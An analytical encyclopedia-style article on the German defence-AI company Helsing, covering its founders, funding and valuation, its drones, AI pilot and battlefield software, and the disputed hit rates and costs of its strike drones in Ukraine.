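# Helsing, the Munich defence-AI company

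## Who founded Helsing, who financed it and how it grew

Helsing is a German defence company based in Munich. It develops artificial intelligence for military use, such as software that merges sensor data into one picture of the battlefield or flies a fighter jet, and since 2024 it has built its own armed drones. It had about 900 employees in 2025. In July 2026 investors valued it at $18 billion, and Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, calls it Europe's largest defence startup. Soldiers, former employees and military experts have questioned whether its products work as well as the company says. Other critics doubt the value of its promises to keep people in charge of killing and to sell only to democracies.

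### The founders and their reasons

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in March 2021. Of the three, Scherf knew the defence business. He had led aerospace and defence work as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and, according to Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe*, served as a special representative at the German defence ministry under Ursula von der Leyen. Contrary Research, whose parent firm is an investor in Helsing's American rival Anduril, says he spent two years at the ministry.

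In 2001 Reil left a doctorate in biology at Oxford to found NaturalMotion, which made software for capturing and synthesising body movement in games and films. He sold it to the games company Zynga in 2014 for $527 million. Köhler, a machine-learning engineer, had worked on medical AI at Helmholtz Zentrum München, a research centre. He concluded that detecting drones was "not so dissimilar from how you would find cancer in large CT scans". His deep-learning company Hellsicht, founded in 2017, became part of Helsing.

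Reil traces the idea to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and what he saw as the failure of Western governments to react. He also cites the 2018 protest by Google employees against a Pentagon contract. According to Contrary Research, Reil could not understand the protest and wondered who would do such work if the best engineers at Google refused. Scherf told Ukrinform that when the three founders first met, in 2020, they already believed that Europe's democracies were under attack. The founders have a commercial reason to tell the story this way, but they did start the company eleven months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the market for their products only really opened up with that invasion.

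### Five rounds of funding

Helsing needs a lot of capital because it pays for development itself and then offers the finished product at a fixed price. Its investors carry the cost and the risk until governments buy. Under a traditional defence contract, the government pays the contractor's costs plus a margin. Sacra's *Helsing*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, says that Helsing's approach aims at margins of 40 to 50%, against the 5 to 10% usual in the industry. Scherf compares the approach to that of the drug companies that began work on Covid vaccines before any state had ordered them.

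The table gives each sum in the currency in which it was reported.

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about €100 million | Prima Materia | over €400 million |
| September 2023 | €209 million | General Catalyst | €1.5 to €1.7 billion (estimates) |
| July 2024 | €450 million | General Catalyst | about €5 billion (reported) |
| June 2025 | €600 million | Prima Materia | €12 billion (reported) |
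| July 2026 | $1.8 billion | none named | $18 billion |

Helsing's investors include Prima Materia, the investment firm of Daniel Ek, who founded the music service Spotify. Some musicians have boycotted Spotify over the investment. Helsing's first funding round raised €102.5 million, according to Contrary Research. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the next two rounds.

Helsing's valuations up to 2025 are less certain than the amounts it raised. For the 2023 round, Munich Startup, a local news site, estimated €1.5 billion, while the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported €1.7 billion. The figures varied nearly threefold the next year, after Helsing (2024) announced the €450 million round. Munich Startup put the company's value at €1.8 to €2.7 billion, *Handelsblatt* at €4.5 billion and Contrary Research at €4.95 billion.

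Prima Materia led the €600 million round of June 2025, joined by Lightspeed, Accel, Plural, General Catalyst, the Swedish arms maker Saab and a new investor, BDT & MSD Partners (Helsing, 2025). The round valued Helsing at €12 billion, which Coulter (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn backed by Goldman and Lightspeed*, converts to $13.7 billion. Sacra writes "$12 billion" beside the euro figure as if the two were equal, which makes the later rise to $18 billion look like 50% rather than a little over 30%.

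Dina notes that press reports in May put the 2026 round at $1.2 billion, but it closed in July at $1.8 billion with the valuation unchanged. Nieuws.nl's *Helsing haalt $1,8 mrd op* (2026) converts that to about €1.6 billion. The round accounts for more than half of the just under €3 billion that Helsing has raised in total.

### Owners and board

In mid-2024 Ek's Prima Materia was the largest shareholder, with around 17%, followed by General Catalyst with about 12% and Saab with about 5%. The two later rounds have changed these proportions, but it is unclear by how much. Sacra writes that Prima Materia doubled its stake in 2025. However, in the English statement quoted in Tech.eu's *Helsing raises €600M, more than doubling valuation to €12BN* (2025), Ek spoke of "doubling down on our investment", which can describe an increase of any size.

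Helsing (2026) describes itself as "predominantly European-owned" but gives no percentages. Dina sees a tension between selling European governments independence from foreign technology and raising much of the latest round from American investors. Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion* (2026) confirms the American investment, listing Dragoneer, Lightspeed, General Catalyst, Iconiq, Disruptive, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, along with a Canadian pension fund. But if the $18 billion includes the new money, as is usual, the whole round bought only a tenth of the company. American firms had also bought shares in earlier rounds, so their total stake is larger than what they bought in this one. These figures are consistent with a European majority but do not prove one. Coulter adds that Helsing has no contracts with the US government.

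Ek and Tom Enders, a former chief executive of Airbus, co-chair the board. The other members are Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of General Catalyst; Denis Mercier, a retired French general who held one of NATO's two top commands; and the three founders. Reil and Scherf are co-chief executives, and Köhler is president.

### What the valuation can show

A startup's valuation is the price investors agree to pay for each new share, multiplied by the total number of shares, old and new. Nobody has tested whether the older shares, which make up nine tenths of Helsing, would sell for the same price. New shares in funding rounds also often carry rights that older ones lack, such as getting money back first if the company is sold at a low price. When they do, the valuation overstates what the company is worth.

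Helsing's sales were tiny compared with its first large valuations. Sacra, citing the company's German annual accounts, gives revenue of €9.6 million for 2023, up from €1.2 million in 2022. The valuation of about €5 billion in July 2024 was some 500 times the previous year's revenue. Comparing the $18 billion valuation of 2026 with 2023 revenue would be meaningless, because the business had changed so much in between. In June 2026, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Helsing's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, still listed 2024 as the year of the latest public accounts for the parent company, Helsing SE.

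Helsing's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2024* covers only one subsidiary, Helsing Germany GmbH, which had an average of 30 employees that year, so it does not show the whole group's losses. The subsidiary carried forward a loss of €49.3 million. At the end of 2022, its liabilities had exceeded its assets by only €2.3 million, according to Helsing's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2022 bis zum 31.12.2022*, so most of the loss probably arose in 2023 and 2024.

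More encouragingly for investors, the 2024 notes also show that customers had paid the subsidiary €67.4 million in advance, seven times Helsing's revenue for 2023. Such payments count as a debt until the company delivers, when they become revenue. According to Sacra, the German armed forces placed a first order worth €269 million for Helsing's drones in February 2026, although the parliament's budget committee capped purchases at €1 billion per producer.

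Helsing's valuation reflects the orders investors expect and, in part, enthusiasm for the whole industry. A week before Helsing's announcement, the German drone maker Quantum Systems had raised $1.2 billion and more than doubled its own valuation, to about $8 billion, according to Reuters. Helsing's investors evidently think European governments will spend heavily on its products. The valuation is little evidence of how often its drones hit their targets under jamming, since a company can win large orders before anyone has settled that question.

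### From software to weapons

Helsing began by putting its software into other companies' weapons. In September 2022 it partnered with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker. That year it also bought Design AI, a small company that specialised in reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. In June 2023 the German government chose Helsing and Saab to modernise the equipment its Eurofighter jets use for electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of an enemy's radio links, radar and satellite navigation. Two months later, according to an investor quoted by Contrary Research, Helsing and its partners won the contract for the AI in the Future Combat Air System, a joint fighter programme of France, Germany and Spain.

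Saab, which bought its stake in September 2023, has been Helsing's lasting partner. It has let Helsing test its AI on the Gripen E fighter jet and build its software into an electronic warfare system, opportunities a software company cannot easily get. In November 2025 Saab's German arm and Helsing signed a three-year Eurofighter contract worth at least €100 million. Helsing's partnership with Rheinmetall fell through in 2024, and Rheinmetall turned to Auterion, a Swiss-American maker of drone software. Contrary Research, summarising an April 2025 press report, cites quarrels over who should lead as one reason Helsing's partnerships had faltered. Airbus agreed in June 2024 to use Helsing's AI in its planned Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that would fly beside crewed jets.

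The war in Ukraine pushed the company towards hardware. According to Ukrinform, Helsing first helped the Ukrainians automate the analysis of satellite radar images, then looked at ways to make artillery more accurate. Its Ukrainian partners said they more urgently needed strike drones that could cope with jamming and fly 40 to 100 kilometres, beyond the reach of ordinary artillery. Helsing put its software into a drone by the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy to create the HF-1. It is a loitering munition, an armed drone that flies to an area, can wait or search there, and destroys itself by hitting its target. The German newspaper *Bild* misleadingly called it a "mini-Taurus", after a German cruise missile.

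Descriptions of such weapons constantly mention GNSS, the general name for satellite navigation systems such as GPS. A "GNSS-denied" place is one where these systems do not work, usually because of jamming. The descriptions also refer to a human *in* the loop, meaning a person must approve each attack before it happens, or *on* the loop, meaning the system carries out the mission itself while a person supervises and can step in. The difference is large, and company descriptions can blur it. Contrary Research's profile says of Helsing's own strike drone, the HX-2, that an operator stays "in or on the loop".

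Helsing presented the HX-2 in December 2024, and in February 2025 Helsing (2025) announced that it would build 6,000 of them for Ukraine, after an earlier order for 4,000 drones. Scherf says the company started making its own drones because customers wanted the new abilities faster than Helsing could fit its finished software into existing weapons. Making drones avoids that delay but brings the problems of a manufacturer. Helsing's first factory, in southern Germany, had a planned capacity of more than 1,000 HX-2s a month, but output was a little over 450 when Ukrinform's correspondent visited the company in the summer of 2025.

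Helsing turned to acquisitions for the hardware expertise and production capacity it lacked. In June 2025 it agreed to buy Grob Aircraft, a Bavarian maker of light aircraft with about 275 employees. Grob brought a factory and people who know how to build airframes. Three months later Helsing unveiled a design for the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet it is developing at Grob. In October 2025 it announced that it would buy Blue Ocean, an Australian developer of underwater drones, subject to approval by a court, regulators and shareholders. The two companies were already working together on a glider that listens for submarines, so the deal would bring the hardware and its production in-house.

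Helsing has also had a setback in its underwater business. It opened a factory for the gliders in Plymouth in November 2025, as part of a promised £350 million investment in Britain. The site closed after the Royal Navy gave the contract for its Atlantic Net sensor system to Ocean Infinity, which had earlier been one of Helsing's partners on the glider.

Software remains part of Helsing's business. In November 2026, the company introduced Clarity, a system that analyses large amounts of data to assess threats and plan a defence, according to dpa-AFX's *Helsing stellt militärische KI-Plattform vor* (2026).

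## The company's case: what its software and weapons do

Helsing's founders believe that defence now depends mainly on software, but that Europe's arms makers still put hardware first. At the company's first press day, in July 2025, Reil and Scherf told journalists that manufacturers traditionally design a very complex aircraft or vehicle and then add software to support it. Helsing tries to start with the sensors and software instead, and to keep the machine that carries them as simple as possible.

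The founders want simple machines because Europe would need so many of them, according to Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025). They argue that Russia has more soldiers and equipment than Europe. Reil estimated that Russia makes or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and stores most of them. Allied tanks could take days or weeks to reach the front, but soldiers could launch a large drone attack very quickly. Helsing's staff cited a briefing that said the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war with Russia. At that rate, sixty days of fighting would take 120,000. The company says the army would need a stock of nearly 200,000, because Russia might destroy 40 to 50% of it in the first hours.

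Helsing also argues that private money makes it faster. It says an established arms maker waits until the government has defined what it wants and spends about 3% on research and development, while venture-funded companies like Helsing spend 30 to 40%. Reil says anyone who waits five to seven years before investing in military AI will never catch up. Köhler adds that the money has to go to a few companies, because an American firm with ten to a thousand times the resources would eventually wipe out many small specialists.

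Köhler has an obvious interest in governments picking champions, but he also has a good technical reason for one company to make many products. Storing data, passing it over a weak network and controlling a vehicle are similar problems in the air and under water. The program that runs Helsing's AI models in the Eurofighter also runs them on a small drone. However, a government with only one serious supplier has nothing to compare that supplier's products with.

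Scherf wants Europe to be able to find and track military targets without depending on others, which is one reason the founders care who owns the company. In July 2025 they said EU investors still held 80% of it. If investors in the 2026 round bought a tenth of Helsing and no older shares changed hands, the EU share would be at least 72%.

### From target report to attack

Helsing's main software for land warfare is Altra. It combines reports from drones and human spotters into one picture of the battlefield and assigns targets to artillery or strike drones. When Helsing (2024) presented the HX-2, it said that a single operator could control several of the drones as a swarm within Altra. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* describes Altra as the core of the drone, so the name seems to cover both the command software and the software on board the drone.

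Köhler explained the course of an HX-2 mission at a briefing that UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* reports:

1. A reconnaissance drone or some other source finds a target. The HX-2 receives its coordinates and a description, for example a main battle tank in position.
2. The operator gives the launch command. A catapult throws the drone into the air, or compressed air pushes it out of a reusable box that can sit on a vehicle.
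3. The drone flies to the target area without a pilot.
4. It searches the area for the reported target.
5. The operator checks what it has found and confirms that this is the target to attack.
6. The drone carries out the attack on its own.

The search is necessary because a tank can drive a long way between the report and the drone's arrival. Even at 220 km/h, the top speed Helsing gives for the final approach, an HX-2 would need 27 minutes to fly 100 kilometres.

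The drone navigates without GNSS. A downward-facing camera films the ground, and software compares hundreds of terrain features with a digital map stored on board to work out the drone's position. The method needs no outside signal, so an enemy cannot jam it by radio, but the camera must be able to see the ground. Helsing says the method works in daylight and in limited visibility.

In the target area, the drone uses automatic target recognition, software that finds and classifies possible targets in the camera image and takes their context into account. Once the attack begins, terminal guidance keeps the drone on its target even if jamming cuts the link to the ground station.

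The radio link is still a weak point, because an operator can confirm a target only if the picture arrives, and jamming may well be heaviest over the target area. Simon Brünjes, who heads Helsing's land business, told journalists that a drone that loses contact breaks off the attack and flies back to the last point where it had a connection. A person must then decide again. The drone probably breaks off only if it loses contact before the operator confirms the target, with terminal guidance covering any later loss. That would reconcile Brünjes's account with the claim that the drone can hit its target without a link, but neither Resilience Media nor Calibre Defence states this explicitly.

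The descriptions also use different terms for the operator's role. UAS Vision describes the operator as "on the loop", while Calibre Defence says "in the loop". "In the loop" is the accurate term for the sequence Köhler described, because the HX-2 cannot attack until a person confirms the target. Brünjes says Helsing could technically leave out the confirmation but keeps it for ethical reasons.

### Training for the last three seconds

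Köhler considers the last three seconds decisive because the drone can correct earlier errors but has no time to correct one made in the final dive. At 220 km/h it covers about 180 metres in those three seconds. The wind near the ground differs from the wind at 100 or 300 metres, and a target vehicle moving at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in the same time, several times its own length. The software has to correct for the wind and the target's movement within milliseconds, or the drone hits the ground beside the target.

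Köhler estimates that calibrating a drone for every kind of condition takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights. Helsing destroyed about 30 drones a week for some two years, or roughly 3,100. With real flights alone, that would have been enough for about one such calibration. Helsing used the flights to collect data for a simulator, in which its engineers can repeat the tests after each change to the software. The simulator cannot replace real flights altogether, because if it models gusts near the ground wrongly, for instance, the software will learn the wrong corrections.

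Köhler acknowledged that if a tank crew notices the HX-2 during its final approach and fires smoke grenades, the drone cannot follow the vehicle's movements and will miss. He wants future software to recognise the smoke, then wait for it to clear or attack from another angle. Helsing also plans to make the drone aim where a tank's protection is weakest.

### The HX-2 and the simpler HF-1

The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, carries up to 4 kilograms of payload and flies up to 100 kilometres. It has two sets of X-shaped wings and four electric propellers at the tail. Published figures differ little. Calibre Defence gives the range as 100 kilometres, and Helsing's launch statement gives it as "up to" 100 kilometres. This agreement is weak confirmation, because the numbers all come from Helsing, and UAS Vision and Calibre Defence both took their articles from the German defence news site Hartpunkt.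 None of these sources states whether the drone can fly 100 kilometres with the full 4-kilogram payload.

The payload bay can hold a warhead up to 110 millimetres across. An anti-tank warhead of this kind uses an explosive to drive a jet of metal through armour. As a rule of thumb, the jet can pierce armour up to ten times as thick as the warhead's diameter. Calibre Defence calculates that a warhead with a 100-millimetre copper disc could pierce a metre of steel in ideal conditions. That is more than enough for the side or roof of a tank, although modern reactive armour and active protection systems would reduce the effect considerably.

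The HF-1, an earlier drone that Helsing made with a Ukrainian partner, uses the same software as the HX-2 in a simpler airframe. Its wings don't allow it to manoeuvre as tightly, and Helsing applied what it learned from the HF-1 when designing the HX-2. By July 2025 the company had delivered 1,950 HF-1s to Ukraine and said that soldiers had used several hundred of them. It showed journalists videos of attacks on stationary and moving targets. The videos are evidence that the software can work in combat, but because Helsing selected them, they don't show how often it does.

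Helsing describes the HX-2 as Europe's answer to the Lancet, a Russian strike drone with a similar wing layout. LostArmour, a pro-Russian group that collects footage of the war, has recorded more than 3,400 Lancet attacks. Drones of this type have proved useful to Russia. Helsing intends the HX-2 to be better and cheaper than the Lancet, but has yet to show that it is.

### Factories and output

Helsing calls its plants "Resilience Factories". In July 2025, Brünjes said the first, in southern Germany, could already make the 450 HX-2s a month that Ukrinform reported, but Helsing would have to hire and train more people to reach the planned 1,000. A second factory was to raise total capacity to about 2,500 a month. The drone's simple construction should help, since assembling the frame without the motors and electronics takes around 45 minutes.

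These numbers are small compared with Helsing's own estimate of what a war would require. An army using 2,000 drones a day would use up a month's output of 450 in under six hours. Even at 2,500 a month, Helsing would need almost seven years to build a stock of 200,000. Other manufacturers would supply part of that stock, and the estimate covers all kinds of autonomous systems. But in 2025 Helsing was far from the mass production its argument depends on.

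The Plymouth glider factory's closure shows the risk of building before governments order. Starting early would have saved time if the Royal Navy had placed the order.

### Centaur, the AI pilot

Centaur is software that flies a fighter jet in combat. Helsing trains it by reinforcement learning in simulated battles. Stephanie Lingemann, who heads the company's air business, says that an AI pilot can gather a million flight hours in 72 hours, while an experienced human pilot retires with about 5,000. The AI's rate requires simulating nearly 14,000 hours of flying every hour. The Aviationist's *Helsing Unveils CA-1 Europa Autonomous UCAV* (2025) reports that Centaur reaches human-level performance in air combat within 24 hours of training. Comparing hours somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because people learn from far fewer examples and the AI can learn only from what the simulator contains.

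Centaur has also flown a real fighter, a Saab Gripen E, over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*. The flights, under a contract from the Swedish defence procurement agency, tested combat beyond visual range, in which pilots use radar and missiles to find and attack each other from far away. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and issued fire commands against another Gripen, which had a human pilot. IET's *Helsing tests AI air combat system as Gripen jet flies autonomously* adds that a safety pilot on board Centaur's aircraft could take back control, and that Helsing planned three flights. Helsing and Saab prepared the first flight in about six months, which supports Helsing's claim to be fast, though part of the credit belongs to Saab, which had designed the Gripen E to accept new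 software easily.

Three flights show that Centaur can control a modern fighter outside the simulator, but they are too few to estimate how often it would beat a good pilot.

In September 2026 Helsing demonstrated its AI pilot, Centaur, in Munich for Germany's digital minister, whom Rhein-Zeitung's *Rüstungsindustrie* (2026) names as Wildberger. In a simulator, Centaur fought a former German military pilot with long experience as a test pilot and a former Mexican air force pilot. The humans lost several times, according to a dpa-AFX report, *KI-Pilot schlägt menschliche Piloten* (2026). The report does not include the number of fights or whether the humans won any.

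Helsing arranged the demonstration itself, and two pilots are a very small sample. A simulator can also favour software trained in simulators, because it reproduces few of the faults and surprises of a real aircraft. Helsing had given journalists a similar demonstration in 2025, in which the AI aircraft dodged a missile at the last second. Lingemann said that no human could have calculated the turn in time. That may be true, but a real aircraft and its sensors might not have allowed the same turn.

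Helsing no longer depends on real military recordings of terrain, enemy aircraft and weather to train the system, according to its chief technology officer, Robert Fink. Engineers enter the landscape, time of day and visibility they want, and an AI generates the surroundings. Fink says this shrinks decades of training to minutes or hours. Training in generated surroundings also makes flights in real aircraft more important as a check, because the surroundings may contain errors that nobody notices on the ground.

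Centaur's lead may not last. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (November 2026) reports that Saab has now built its own AI agents and flown them on the Gripen E in trials of combat beyond visual range. Saab, which is both a shareholder in Helsing and its partner, can now do some of the work it once needed Helsing for.

### The CA-1 Europa

Helsing wants to put Centaur into its own uncrewed jet, the CA-1 Europa. The version Helsing showed in September 2025 was a "full-size design study", according to Breaking Defense's *Germany’s Helsing unveils AI enabled CA-1 Europa UCAV* (2025). At the time, Helsing put the weight at three to five tons and aimed for service in 2029. It now plans an 11-metre aircraft with a take-off weight of four tonnes. Helsing's *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle* lists an internal weapons bay and various missions.

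As of September 2026 the aircraft had not flown, and Helsing planned the first test flight for 2027. That leaves about two years to test the aircraft, arm it and bring it into service, a demanding schedule for a company that has never built a combat jet. Suppliers have begun to deliver, however. The German sensor maker Hensoldt is providing three missile warning systems, the first order it has received for that product (Joint Forces News, *HENSOLDT Supplies CAIRAS for Helsing CA-1 Europa*, 2026). In June 2026 Helsing also presented a version that would jam enemy radar, and promised to have the jammer ready in 2031 (Aviation Week, *Helsing Targets Electronic Attack Europa CCA For 2031*).

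The CA-1 would carry two further programs, Symphony and Cirra. Symphony coordinates several autonomous aircraft on one mission. Cirra, which Helsing is also developing for the Eurofighter, runs on board the aircraft. It classifies unknown air-defence radars and estimates what their operators intend, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing secures major contract to deliver AI for Eurofighter’s next-generation EW capabilities*. This helps when a modern radar changes its signals and the crew can no longer recognise it from a list of known ones.

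### Underwater sensing, air defence and Clarity

Lura does comparable work under water. Helsing trained it on terabytes of underwater sound with help from naval sonar operators, so that it could learn how they reach their judgements. Lura first classifies a noise, for example as a fishing boat. It can then check whether it has heard the same sound before, in some cases name the ship, and work out its position, course and speed. The underwater glider that carries it, the SG-1 Fathom, is a simple machine of a type already common in commercial use.

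Helsing is new to air defence. In October 2026 it introduced the AD-1 and AD-2 interceptors, weapons for destroying airborne threats. Linnemann (2026), in *Clarity*, mentions Helsing's new air-defence system, CONTRA, among the products that had recently drawn attention to the company.

Clarity, which followed in November 2026, applies the idea behind Altra to much more information. It draws on satellites, drones, public sources, written reports and a military unit's existing systems. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that each carry out a specialised task, process this material in parallel. They map enemy forces and positions, link each assessment to its evidence, and prepare the data a suitable weapon would need. An operator checks the evidence and must approve any transfer to a weapon, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026).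 Linnemann adds that the system is supposed to record each decision with the name of the person who made it.

Clarity enters a market that the American company Palantir leads. Helsing's main selling point is that the software runs on the customer's own computers and stays under European control. When Helsing launched Clarity, it named no military customers and gave no date for the software to enter service, so no one can yet judge whether it speeds up an army's work.

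### The German combat cloud

Helsing's largest software opportunity came from the failure of a European project. Helsing and its partners were to supply the AI for the Future Combat Air System, but the project's joint fighter was cancelled in June 2026 after a long quarrel between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault. Germany decided to build its own version of the "combat cloud", the software that lets crewed jets, drones, sensors and weapons share what they detect. That month the government was preparing a €580 million contract for Helsing, according to The Next Web's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026), which relies on documents seen by Politico.

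Helsing would deliver the operating system, the autonomy software, two experimental uncrewed aircraft and two ground control stations. The defence ministry had considered four possible main contractors, including Airbus, and concluded that only Helsing had supplied all the evidence it required. It cited national security as its reason for not holding an open competition. Officials noted the contradiction in having one company build a system that should avoid dependence on any single supplier.

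In July 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved a little over €220 million for the project, according to CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026). By early November Helsing had given the procurement office the operating system's source code. The office can now adapt the code and let other companies add to it, which partly addresses the worry about dependence.

The reports give no date for a contract signing. Helsing almost certainly has a contract for the first part, since it is already delivering. The remaining €360 million or so is probably for the second stage, which the ministry planned for 2027 without another vote in parliament. It is unclear whether Germany has committed to that stage.

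Helsing delivered the code about four months after the committee's approval, and the procurement office still has to test it on the experimental aircraft. The company had probably written much of the code beforehand at its own expense, as its business model suggests. But under the planned payment terms, the state would reimburse Helsing for experimental work up to a price ceiling, so taxpayers would carry some of the risk that the founders say their investors take on.

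## The dispute over performance: test ranges and the Ukrainian front

Helsing was to supply Ukraine with 10,000 strike drones. A deal signed in 2024 covered 4,000 of the simpler HF-1, and the company announced the other 6,000, all HX-2s, in February 2025. The German government pays for the drones, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). In April 2025, however, the German defence ministry had not yet committed money for the HX-2s and was waiting for Helsing to meet its basic conditions, according to *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones*, the Ukrainian news site Militarnyi's account of a Bloomberg report.

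Helsing supplied HF-1s first. By July 2025 it had delivered 1,950 and had 2,050 left to deliver, Brünjes said in Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine’s defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions*. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal presentation from the German defence ministry. According to Kyiv Post's summary, about 40% of the HF-1s delivered, or nearly 800 drones, were still in Ukrainian storage in November 2025, and the parties were converting the contract so that Ukraine would get HX-2s instead. Helsing says the contract provided for this switch from the beginning.

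*Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (Kutielieva and Balachuk) mentions 600 HF-1s from a German aid package of January 2025, which the 1,950 probably include. The conversion can cover at most the 2,050 that Helsing still owed in July 2025.

The number of HX-2s in Ukraine is harder to establish. In January 2026 Helsing said it was delivering "several hundred drones per month", without saying how many were HX-2s. In July 2026 it had HX-2s for Ukraine in series production, according to 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України* (2026), which relies on the *New York Times*.

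### The price of a hit

Bloomberg's April 2025 report was mainly about price. Oleksandr Karpiuk, a Ukrainian soldier, said an HF-1 cost €16,700, which he thought far too much for a plywood drone. He said a similar drone cost no more than €2,200. Helsing's Ukrainian partner, Terminal Autonomy, had advertised the HF-1 without Helsing's software for up to €1,800. If Karpiuk's figure is right, almost €15,000 of the price was for the software and whatever else Helsing added.

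Brünjes denied that the drone cost that much but would not give the real price. He said that the German and Ukrainian defence ministries had found the pricing acceptable, and that drones with Helsing's software had destroyed equipment worth up to 20 times their cost. That is the best case, and even a good average would not prove the price was justified, because a cheaper drone might have destroyed the same equipment.

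A better comparison is the cost per hit, which is a drone's price divided by its hit rate. By Karpiuk's figures, the HF-1 costs 7.6 times as much as the cheaper drone, so it must hit 7.6 times as often to match its cost per hit. If the cheaper drone hits on one launch in ten, each hit costs €22,000, and the HF-1 needs a hit rate of 76% to match it. If the cheaper drone hits more than about 13% of the time, the HF-1 cannot match it even if it never misses.

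This calculation somewhat favours the cheap drone. It leaves out the crew's risk of being found each time they launch, and it assumes that both drones can reach the same targets. It also depends on a price that Helsing disputes.

Soldiers also complained that much cheaper drones had better software. But Maksym Sheremet, who founded a drone laboratory in Kyiv, told Bloomberg that Helsing's Altra software still had problems but worked really well and could hit targets up to 75 kilometres away. Helsing was updating the software every week, so both descriptions may have been accurate at different times.

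### The ministry's presentation

The presentation that Bloomberg saw is dated 20 November 2025. A unit under General Gunter Schneider, head of the armed forces department at the German defence ministry, prepared it. It contains two criticisms of the HX-2.

One reported problem was that only 25% of the drones launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. Three of Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. A faulty catapult is a serious nuisance at the front, but it is fairly easy to fix and has nothing to do with AI. None of the accounts gives the number of attempts, so the 25% could mean one launch in four attempts or ten in forty.

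The other criticism concerns capabilities central to what Helsing sells. Both the HF-1 and the HX-2 were supposed to have terminal guidance, mid-course guidance and software that finds targets in the camera picture. According to the presentation, the drones lacked the components for all three. Three people also told Bloomberg that jamming near the front cut the link between drone and operator. Terminal guidance is meant to compensate for the loss of that link in the final seconds of flight, so a drone without it would be much easier to stop.

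Part of this may have been Ukraine's choice. According to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*, Brünjes told journalists in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. That could explain why the target-finding software was missing, but not the lack of terminal guidance, which takes over only after a person has chosen the target.

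Bloomberg also spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones performed. The ministry said its leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, but did not call it false. Helsing said it did not know of the document and rejected many of the findings, including the high rate of failed launches. The officials who wrote it had no obvious reason to discredit a weapon their own government was paying for. But they were relaying the results of tests that Ukrainians had carried out, and may have made mistakes.

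### Five hits in fourteen

Later that January the German newspaper *Welt* reported on a Ukrainian document that the German ministry had received. The document recorded five hits in 14 deployments of the HX-2, a hit rate of 36%. Politico saw the same figures in ministry information, and ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026) reproduces Politico's article.

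The document attributed most of the failures to the drone itself. The video link was unstable, and the fixed camera had no zoom, so operators had to fly close to a target to identify it and lost drones doing so. Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* also reports these faults, but adds that Russian jamming lowered the hit rate. The two explanations may overlap, since jamming can make a video link unstable.

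It is also unclear whether the 14 deployments included drones that never left the catapult. If they did, and only a quarter launched, at most four would have flown, too few for five hits. Either the document left out failed launches or the two sets of figures come from different tests. If it left them out, the hit rate across all the drones that crews set up was lower than 36%.

Helsing replied that only a "low double-digit" number of HX-2s had flown at the front, too few for any reliable conclusion. The company has a point, because five hits in 14 fit a true hit rate anywhere from roughly 13% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). But even 65% is well below the near-perfect results Helsing cites from military tests.

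The small numbers also weaken Helsing's own case, because the company's 19 January statement that the army had "successfully tested" the HX-2 in front-line operations rests on the same few flights (Helsing, 2026). Officials and company representatives argued more convincingly, according to Defence24, that the 14 deployments involved an earlier configuration of the drone and that quick upgrades could raise the hit rate.

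### Helsing's reply and the demand from units

In the same statement, Helsing disputed Bloomberg's report that Ukraine was holding off on new orders. It said that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the HX-2 and that the unit that had tested the drone wanted over 1,000 more. The army had approved the HX-2 for use at the front and listed it in a central ordering system.

These claims do not quite contradict Bloomberg. A unit can want more drones while the government in Kyiv declines to request them, and Germany was planning no follow-up order until Ukraine showed interest. Units also do not pay for drones that Germany finances, so their requests are weak evidence of value for money. Still, a crew risks its life at every launch and has little reason to ask for a thousand drones that mostly fail. Only Helsing has reported the testing unit's request, but if the unit made it, it is good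 evidence that the soldiers saw something useful in the HX-2.

### Near-perfect scores in military tests

In its statement, Helsing also cites hit rates "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, but does not say how many drones flew. Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* that General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, supported the company in December 2025, saying the drones had hit with a probability of more than 90% in recent tests. Breuer had access to the German results and did not work for Helsing, so his statement is better evidence than a press release. But the armed forces were about to ask parliament for money to buy the drones, so they too had an interest in good results.

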